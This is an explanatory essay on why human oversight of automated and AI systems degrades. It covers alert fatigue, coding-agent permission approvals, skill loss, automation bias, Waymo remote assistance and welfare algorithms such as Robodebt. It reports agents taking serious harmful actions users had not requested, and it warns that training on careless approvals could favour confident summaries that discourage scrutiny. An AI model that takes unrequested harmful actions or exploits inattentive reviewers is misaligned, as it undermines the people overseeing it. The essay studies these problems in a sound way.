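Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. When doctors prescribe by computer, the software warns them about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, but they can override these warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where 5.1 million prescribed medications produced 4.4 million alerts. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%. Inpatient staff received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered.

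Override rates have long been high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. It also cites early studies with rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and recent ones with rates of 91% to 96%.

Many of these overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care between 2009 and 2011. The practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, and their staff accepted 40% of the rest, far more than in the hospitals above. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

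In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At three minutes per alert, analysts would need about 500 hours to find one linked to an attack.

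Analysts cope with the volume of alerts by writing rules that suppress whole categories, or by skimming for the ones the software rates as severe. An attacker who triggers only suppressed or low-severity alerts then goes unnoticed. The volume of alerts is better documented than its effect on judgement, for which Ndichu and colleagues rely mainly on self-reports from analysts and practitioners.

### Permission requests from coding agents

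Coding agents ask for permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

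By June 2026, nearly half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks turned off.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. After about 750 sessions, users automatically approve every action in over 40% of sessions, twice the share among new users, according to The Decoder. They also interrupt the agent during about 9% of its work steps, compared with about 5% for new users. The extra interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying attention, although interruption rates don't measure how many harmful actions they miss.

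Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so repetition can explain only part of the failure. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers may take more care when their own code is at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

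The company's screening software blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Nobody assigned the two modes at random, so users may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automatic screening. No other maker of coding agents appears to have published comparable approval rates.

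### How to tell whether anyone is reading

A high approval rate does not show whether a reviewer is paying attention. If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all the requests that should be refused.

The best evidence of how well reviewers are checking requests comes from planting known errors among real requests and measuring the share they catch. Experts can also re-read a sample of approved requests without knowing what the first reviewer decided, much as the researchers did with the prescribers' overrides.

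Logs provide weaker evidence of whether reviewers are reading requests, but they are easier to collect. If a request takes 30 seconds to read and the typical approval comes after four seconds, most reviewers are not reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated requests and look up more information when the stakes are higher. A falling refusal rate is also a warning sign, unless the system has improved or the mix of requests has changed.

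These logs are a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know that a manager tracks their review times can inflate them by leaving a request open while they do something else. A deployer gets more accurate data if it uses the logs to reduce the number of requests and keeps the data out of performance reviews.

### The case against approving every step

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to understand what the agent is doing, judge it critically and know the underlying work. But an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. For example, experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes automated tests. They also lose practice because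 they do less of the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, explaining that overseers become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

The paper adds that careless approvals could make future systems harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals can favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which give users even less reason to look closely.

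This position paper has no experiment of its own, and its evidence is uneven. Decades of research have documented automation bias and loss of attention, but the paper's claims about agents rest partly on developers' accounts of their own work. The training loop is a plausible risk that nobody has yet shown in a deployed agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi distinguish agents from search engines in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. They partly accept that better tools would solve the problem, and they propose several. But they point out that an explanation can be wrong, or can lead people to agree before they have thought for themselves, and that no display can make up for too many requests in a working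 day.

Amazon's security staff reached a similar conclusion from practice in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which Mark Ryland, Riggs Goodman III and Todd MacDermid of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published in April 2026. They warn that if every action needs approval, the decision becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and liability falls on people the arrangement has set up to fail. They want a person to decide only on high-consequence operations, such as changing valuable production data, starting a financial transaction or sending sensitive information outside the company. They say fixed limits outside the agent's control should govern what else it can do.

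Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine compared them to emergency-room nurses, who run to every alarm on their first day but respond less after weeks of false ones. Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity in the logs, tight limits on what it may do, and a named person who remains responsible for the result.

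Naming a responsible person may make employees more careful about how they set up an agent, but it doesn't stop a harmful action already under way, so the technical limits have to do that. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, also notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step.

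Amazon still uses human review. After several outages of its retail website in March 2026, it required additional reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal page. AWS's principles leave room for a senior engineer to review a risky change, which is quite different from a user clicking through 200 requests.

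### When asking a person still works

Frequent approval can be worth the effort at the start of a deployment. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, accepts most of the criticism but points out that people learn what a system does by reading every output early on. In the benefits office, caseworkers would find the problem with seasonal workers this way, which no list of risky actions would have predicted. Frequent approval becomes a problem when the office keeps requiring it after the caseworkers have stopped learning from it.

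Later, people can still pay real attention to a few well-chosen requests. The rejected plans and the screened drug alerts both suggest this, although neither comes from a controlled comparison. Sending fewer requests is consistent with the finding that people miss a larger share of rare targets, because that finding depends on the proportion of items a person reads that are harmful. Removing harmless requests raises that proportion, while removing requests at random leaves it unchanged.

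Claude Code's automatic mode screens most actions by itself and returns to manual approval if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Cutting the number of requests

A deployer should first measure how many requests each person gets per hour and how long each request takes to read properly. Suppose the benefits office adds an AI agent that gathers records, writes letters, prepares payment decisions and asks a caseworker for permission at every step.

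| Request | Per hour | Time to read each | What the office changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a record | 40 | 30 seconds | No request, but the agent can open only the current claimant's records |
| Save a draft letter | 13 | 30 seconds | No request, because the caseworker will see the letter before it goes out |
| Send a letter | 6 | 30 seconds | One grouped request per claimant |
| Stop a payment | 1 | 20 minutes | A separate request, with the full file |

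Reading all 60 requests properly would take the caseworker nearly 50 minutes of every hour, so they will probably approve the payment decision as quickly as the rest. After the changes, reading takes 23 minutes, including 20 for the payment decision, which could leave someone without rent money.

The office can then look for requests that caseworkers never refuse, such as those to open a record. A complete lack of refusals may mean that the requests are safe or that nobody reads them, so a careful person should re-read a random sample first. If that person finds no errors in n requests, then with about 95% confidence

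true error rate < 3 ÷ n

Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At 40 requests an hour, that could mean about three wrongly opened records per caseworker per day. This might be acceptable if the agent can open only records it is entitled to see. For actions that could do serious damage, the office would need a much larger sample, or should keep requiring approval.

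Grouping works best when the requests belong to one piece of work, such as all the letters to one claimant. The caseworker can then notice if two letters contradict each other. A caseworker given a group of 50 unrelated letters is tempted to approve them all with one click, and can miss a harmful one. The caseworker should also be able to refuse one item without rejecting the whole group.

Individual approval makes sense mainly for actions that are impossible or very hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, transferring money or publishing private information. If actions can be reversed for a week without harm, reviewers have a week to catch mistakes, so the office can let the actions go ahead and review a sample the next day. Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects as well as the software. The office can restore a stopped payment with one click, but by then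 the claimant may have missed the rent.

AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened. It also recommends giving the agent more freedom one type of operation at a time, so a good record on letters does not justify dropping approval for payments.

The record also applies only to the system that produced it. A new model, an edited instruction, an added tool or a change in benefit law can introduce errors that the old sample could not contain. After each change, the office should recalculate how many flags to expect and check a new sample. Until it has the results, it can bring back some of the approval requests it removed and cut the agent's workload so the caseworkers have time to read them.

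## Training overseers and keeping their skills

With fewer requests to read, a caseworker can spend twenty minutes on an AI system's proposal to stop a payment, but that time is useful only if they can recognize a wrong proposal. An overseer needs to know the underlying task, the system's known failures, how to stop the system and the local rules, and knowing one of these well does not make up for not knowing another.

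| What the overseer must know | In the control room | In the benefits office | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underlying task | Reading a traffic scene from camera images | Working out what a claimant is entitled to | Cases with the AI's suggestion hidden |
| Known failures | Objects and situations the software confuses | The algorithm's habit of spreading seasonal wages over a year | Cases in which the AI is wrong |
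| The stop procedure | Halting one car or all of them, even when the usual console is down | Blocking one payment, or suspending all the algorithm's proposals | A timed rehearsal |
| Local rules | School buses, trams and emergency vehicles in each city | Current benefit law and its exceptions | Cases in which the rules differ from those elsewhere |

A new employee with years of experience in the task may still know nothing about how the system fails. That knowledge can come only from the provider and the deployer's own error records. Boeing left MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down, out of the pilots' manual. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding MCAS partly to inadequate training.

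### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why automation leaves people less prepared for a machine's failures. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert worker who has spent months watching may be clumsy at the controls. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, and they learn good strategies only by trying them and seeing the results. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than the job used to require.

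Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by doing it, experience their successors would lack. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting workers control the process by hand briefly each shift, or using a simulator where that was unsafe. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should also teach general ways of diagnosing problems.

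This argument was about industrial plants, and it did not establish how much skill people lose or how fast. Later studies have measured parts of this.

### What studies of skill loss have found

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising failed instruments. Pilots seemed to keep these mental skills better if they had stayed actively engaged while the automation was flying. The study didn't measure the pilots' skills before they began using automation, so it doesn't show how much they had lost. Overseers of AI may still face a similar problem, because their work is mostly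 judgement.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for marking suspicious growths on the screen in late 2021. After that, whether a colonoscopy used the tool depended on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction, excluding the first 100 at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool.

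The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggest that doctors accustomed to AI assistance become less motivated and less focused without it.

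But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, and the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but this cannot account for unrecorded differences. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

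Two other results from the study are also reasons for caution. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than without AI in the first. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the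 fall in the Polish study. The seven less experienced doctors found such growths in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. The change between the first and last periods was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors were also gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If both results are right, the loss of skill may come from a habit of relying on AI, and may fade once doctors stop using it. That would be less reassuring for an overseer who uses an AI every day and must suddenly work without it or notice that it is wrong, a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

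Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection in colonoscopy did not decline over three years of using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons. On present evidence, skill loss from using AI in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven.

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. One short exercise cannot show what happens over a career, but the result fits Bainbridge's concern about the second generation of operators.

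### Experience, training and automation bias

A person with good unaided judgement may not use it when a machine offers an answer. The 2023 mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, tested this with 27 radiologists. The first ten suggestions from the supposed AI were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

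Radiologists at all experience levels graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so radiologists might take more care in a clinic.

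A smaller study found that experience had a more complete protective effect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of harmless scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this result might not hold for other experts. The false marks also tested only whether readers would accept an alarm, not whether they would notice something the AI had missed.

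In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed a wrong instruction from the computer, but not how often they missed a problem the computer had failed to report. A caseworker with the same training might reject more wrongful payment stops but still overlook an underpayment that the algorithm hadn't flagged.

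Experiencing a system's errors during training seems to make people check its advice more carefully than just being told about them. Jennifer Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. All were told the computer could be wrong, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the evidence than the others before accepting a diagnosis, though they still did not check everything they should have.

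A longer course did not remove the bias either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73% for diagnosis, compared with 85% for those given advice without errors. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial shows that a large effect remained but not whether training reduced it.

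A deployer should build training around real mistakes its own system has made, including cases where the system flagged nothing. Lectures and on-screen warnings are cheaper, but there is little reason to expect them to help much.

### The Austin school bus incident

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, but drove past after a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No" to the car's question about active signals. Investigators have not established that poor training caused the error, though it looks like a training failure.

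The NTSB established this sequence partly from video and found that five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car. Its preliminary report does not explain the assistant's answer or describe the images on the assistant's screen, the time taken to reply or the assistant's training. The assistant may have misread a clear image, received an old or blurred one, or pressed the wrong button. Training would mainly help with misreading, while the other problems call for a better connection or console.

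The question was about what was visible, so not knowing the relevant Texas law would not by itself explain the assistant's answer. The answer does not fully explain the incident either, because Waymo's software can reject advice and did not do so here.

A software fault had also caused cars to pass school buses. In a recall report filed with NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the stop arm had folded away. The company had updated its cars by mid-November, but most of the known violations came later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out why the update had not prevented the later violations.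 Until NHTSA finds out, nobody outside the company can judge how many involved a wrong answer from a person.

Waymo says it has received no citations involving a school bus since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). But citations undercount violations, because a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. The NTSB has added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB had not published a final report by early December 2026. Philip Koopman, a robotaxi safety specialist, predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report would take 12 to 24 months.

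### Assistants without American licences

The incident became part of a dispute about who should be allowed to advise driverless cars. Waymo has assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Senator Edward J. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, because traffic rules differ between countries and a licence test is the most basic check that someone knows them. None of the other six companies it questioned has a similar policy.

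Waymo replies that its assistants advise the cars without driving them. It checks their driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs before and during employment, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. Only the American team that handles collisions can move a stopped car.

These checks remove some unsuitable applicants, but they do not show whether an assistant can recognise a school bus signal in a camera image or knows what the law then requires. An American licence does not show that an assistant can recognise the signal either, and school bus laws vary even between states. A better test would give assistants in every centre the same recorded scenes from the cities they serve and compare their error rates. Waymo has not published such figures.

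The Austin case is weak evidence for either side. The assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's staff presumably hold American licences, but neither the company nor the NTSB has publicly confirmed that this assistant had one. Markey's office raised this as an open question. If the assistant did have a licence, it did not prevent the mistake, but one mistake cannot show whether assistants abroad make more.

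### A training plan with intervals

No trial appears to have compared training intervals for overseers of AI, so the intervals below are starting points. The control room should lengthen or shorten them based on its own error records.

| Training | What the remote assistant does | When | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial qualification | Judges scenes without AI, reviews wrong suggestions, rehearses stops, then works beside an experienced colleague | Before working alone | Several weeks |
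| Practice without the AI | Describes recorded scenes before seeing the software's interpretation | Monthly | 1 hour |
| Rehearsed stop | Halts a simulated car, sometimes by the backup route | Monthly | 10 minutes |
| Review of known failures | Works through recent mistakes by the software and by assistants | Every three months | 1 hour |
| Requalification after an update | Judges cases in which the new version behaves differently | Before handling its requests | 30 minutes |
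| Full requalification | Repeats all the initial tests | Yearly, or after three months away | 1 day |

With an update every two weeks, training after the initial course takes about 39 hours a year per assistant, or 2% of a 40-hour working week. Across the control room's 36 assistants, that is roughly the productive time of one extra person. The deployer has to include this time in its staffing calculation, or supervisors will cancel the training whenever the queue is long.

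The initial tests should be long enough to distinguish skill from luck. By the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for approval requests, a candidate who makes no mistakes in 30 cases probably has an error rate below 10%. After only ten cases without a mistake, the error rate could still be nearly 30%. Even a long test will overstate how well the candidate will do at work, because wrong suggestions are much less common there and people catch a smaller share of problems when they see them less often.

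The benefits office's four caseworkers could practice without the AI by each deciding one real file a day before opening the algorithm's proposal. That would cover about 7% of the 60 daily proposals and give each person about 20 unaided decisions a month. It would also catch some of the algorithm's errors, because the caseworkers would form their own view before seeing the proposal.

Overseers need to rehearse stops often because they rarely perform them and have to do so quickly. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is also rare and urgent. In a 2019 trial, Robert Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every month or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% every twelve months. Stopping a car from a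 console takes less physical skill, so overseers might forget it more slowly, but practising would take only ten minutes a month and would show whether they do.

Updates require a different approach because they can suddenly make overseers' knowledge out of date. Before a release, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and list the cases where the results differ. Overseers then study that list instead of repeating the whole course. They should always requalify after an update that changes the stop procedure or the wording of the car's questions. A deployer that buys its system from another company needs a contract that guarantees notice of such changes, since the software may otherwise update itself during a shift.

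### How lapses show

Overseers may not notice that their skills have faded, especially if the AI is usually right. A deployer can distinguish between different kinds of lapses by comparing an overseer's results with and without the AI.

| Pattern in the results | Likely lapse | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions without the AI, poor ones when it is wrong | Automation bias | Finding real errors by the system |
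| Poor decisions even without the AI | The underlying task | Unaided work, with feedback from an expert |
| Correct decisions, but slow or failed stops | The stop procedure | Rehearsals, including the backup route |
| Mistakes concentrated in one city or type of claim | Local rules | Cases that turn on those rules |
| Mistakes that begin after an update | Knowledge of the system's failures | Cases that the new version handles differently |

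One person's monthly results are too few to support firm conclusions, so a supervisor should look for a pattern over several months or across a team. If everyone starts making the same mistake in the same week, the cause is more likely an update or a poor instruction than a sudden loss of skill.

An overseer who clearly fails a check should stop handling that type of case, without losing pay, until they pass again. Someone also has to review the decisions they have made since they last passed. That review covers at most a month of cases if checks are monthly, but it could cover a year's worth if they are yearly, including payments that claimants should have received long ago.

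## Giving overseers time and authority to disagree

A benefits office can hire qualified caseworkers, train them well and give them sensible shifts, and still approve nearly everything its algorithm proposes. This happens when caseworkers can agree with one click but don't have time to disagree, or get into trouble when they do. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Loop* that agencies often adopt AI to process large numbers of claims more efficiently. Careful review reduces that gain, so managers have a reason to keep reviews short.

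### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is

time per case = reviewers × review hours each ÷ cases

Suppose a larger benefits office than the one in the earlier examples has 12 reviewers, who each have six hours a day for reviewing, and an algorithm that makes 2,600 proposals a day:

12 × 6 × 60 minutes ÷ 2,600 ≈ 1.7 minutes

In that time a reviewer can open the file, read the algorithm's summary and notice an obvious gap, but cannot work out which months a claimant was employed, let alone ask for a payslip. If a full review takes twenty minutes, as in the earlier example, the 12 reviewers together can complete 216 a day, about as many as each now has to review alone. Reviewing all 2,600 properly would take 145 people.

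The twenty minutes are an assumption. No one appears to have published a measurement of how long it takes to review an algorithm's benefit decision properly, so each office has to measure this itself. A short review can be careful. The English mammogram readers described earlier averaged 55 to 74 seconds per case, but they were looking at standard images for signs of one disease. The EDPS notes that an overseer needs less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence.

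Averages also hide the difficult cases. Suppose only 5% of the 2,600 proposals need 20 minutes each and the rest need one minute each. The work then takes 84.5 hours, but the reviewers have only 72. They can hardly save time on the one-minute cases, so they will probably take it from the difficult ones, which would get about 14 minutes each instead of 20.

### Why agreeing is easier

Reviewers can learn to avoid overriding the system if doing so requires extra paperwork, even when overrides are allowed. If rejecting a proposal means filling in a 15-minute form, each rejection uses up the time for nine other cases. A daily target makes this worse because it counts approvals and rejections equally, although rejections take longer.

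Fear of blame has a similar effect, and a simple model shows how large it can be. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a proposal is wrong. A reviewer who wants to attract as little blame as possible overrides only if

p ÷ (1 − p) > blame for a wrong override ÷ blame for a wrong approval

If the office blames reviewers equally for approving a wrong proposal and for overriding a correct one, they override when they think the proposal is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a correct proposal brings ten times as much blame, they override only when they are at least 91% sure it is wrong. But wrongly stopping someone's rent money may do three times as much harm as wrongly paying it for another month, in which case reviewers should reject a proposal to stop the payment whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 25%. These figures are invented, but they show how a conscientious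 reviewer can approve a proposal they think is probably wrong.

Some reviewers have no authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS. Such a group can do harm, because people tend to trust an AI system more when a person is involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that this trust is unwarranted if the person can't change the decision.

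### Poland's profiling of job seekers

The Polish employment service's algorithm, described earlier, calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and the main obstacle to finding work, and then proposed one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while 38% of local offices offered no programme at all for those in the third, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016).

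Early statistics showed that staff overrode just under 1% of the algorithm's proposals, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Later research put the share below 4%. Both figures are low, though they may cover different periods or count corrections differently.

AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason, followed by fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. According to the EDPS, some of the local managers who discouraged overrides similarly feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Career counsellors in Polish labour offices had an average of 863 clients each in 2014, and the OECD puts the average across all labour office employees at 95. Neither figure is exactly the caseload of the staff who did the profiling. Still, a counsellor with 863 clients who spent 1,700 working hours a year entirely on them would have had about two hours for each.

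The rules also favoured agreeing with the algorithm. Staff had to justify their decision only when they departed from its proposal, which they could do only in exceptional circumstances. The Panoptykon Foundation found that even the staff did not know the criteria behind the profiles, which made it hard to argue that a particular result was wrong. Job seekers could request a new profile only if their lives had changed since the last one, so they could not use a request to correct what they thought was a mistake by the office.

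Staff agreed with the algorithm less often than the override rate suggests. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. An office can find a profile useless without thinking it wrong, but staff who agreed with 96% or more of the results would not have given these answers.

Some staff changed the answers they entered so that the algorithm would propose the profile they wanted, and then accepted it, so their disagreement did not appear in the statistics. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who adjusted the profile to the job seeker's wishes, others who treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and many who treated the computer's answer as final. The help a person received could therefore depend on which clerk they saw.

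Overrides could not have corrected the system's most basic problem, which was how the ministry set the share of job seekers in each profile. The ministry had tuned the scoring so that about 60% would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the other two, and it later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It based these shares partly on practical and economic considerations, without statistically estimating people's chances of finding work. A caseworker could move one person to another profile but could not change the decision about how to divide the money.

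The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Jędrzej Niklas wrote both the AlgorithmWatch and HIIG articles, so the two are not independent evidence. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) combined several methods and reached the compatible conclusion that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how caseworkers oversaw the algorithm. No study tested giving some offices more time and others more authority, so it is unclear which would have helped more.

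### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed much of the human review and rushed some of the rest. Previously, compliance officers investigated selected cases in which a welfare recipient's reported income didn't match the tax office's figures, and they could ask employers for payslips. The agency handled about 20,000 such cases a year. In 2016 it began sending letters automatically, at up to 20,000 a week.

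The letters asked people to explain mismatches that were often several years old. If they didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, the system generally spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that. A caseworker caught this error for the seasonal worker in the earlier example, but here there was often no caseworker to catch it. The government had promised large budget savings, which depended on pursuing far more cases without paying officers to investigate each one.

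The EDPS blames performance targets for hurried reviews. Changing those targets might have helped when an officer was reviewing a case, but not when the system had calculated a debt and no officer had checked it.

Some staff did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to warn that the scheme was treating people unfairly. Taylor had no power to stop the notices while someone investigated the complaint, and the scheme continued until late 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

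### Reviews that last seconds

Journalists have reported reviews much shorter than 1.7 minutes. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had already flagged the claims as mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and a former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 at a time. Cigna replied that the software used simple sorting, not AI, and helped to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. Patients could still be billed for treatment after a claim was rejected, but Cigna said that the software did not deny anyone care because the review took place afterwards.

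Content moderators often review posts that software has flagged, and the EDPS says they have to assess the harm within seconds. In 2017 The Guardian reported that Facebook's moderators often had about ten seconds to make a decision. Facebook wrote the following year that it set no quota of posts and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. It said they could recognise nudity within seconds, while an impersonation case could take much longer. Both accounts could be true if they describe different posts, or if one describes policy at headquarters and the other describes practice at a subcontractor.

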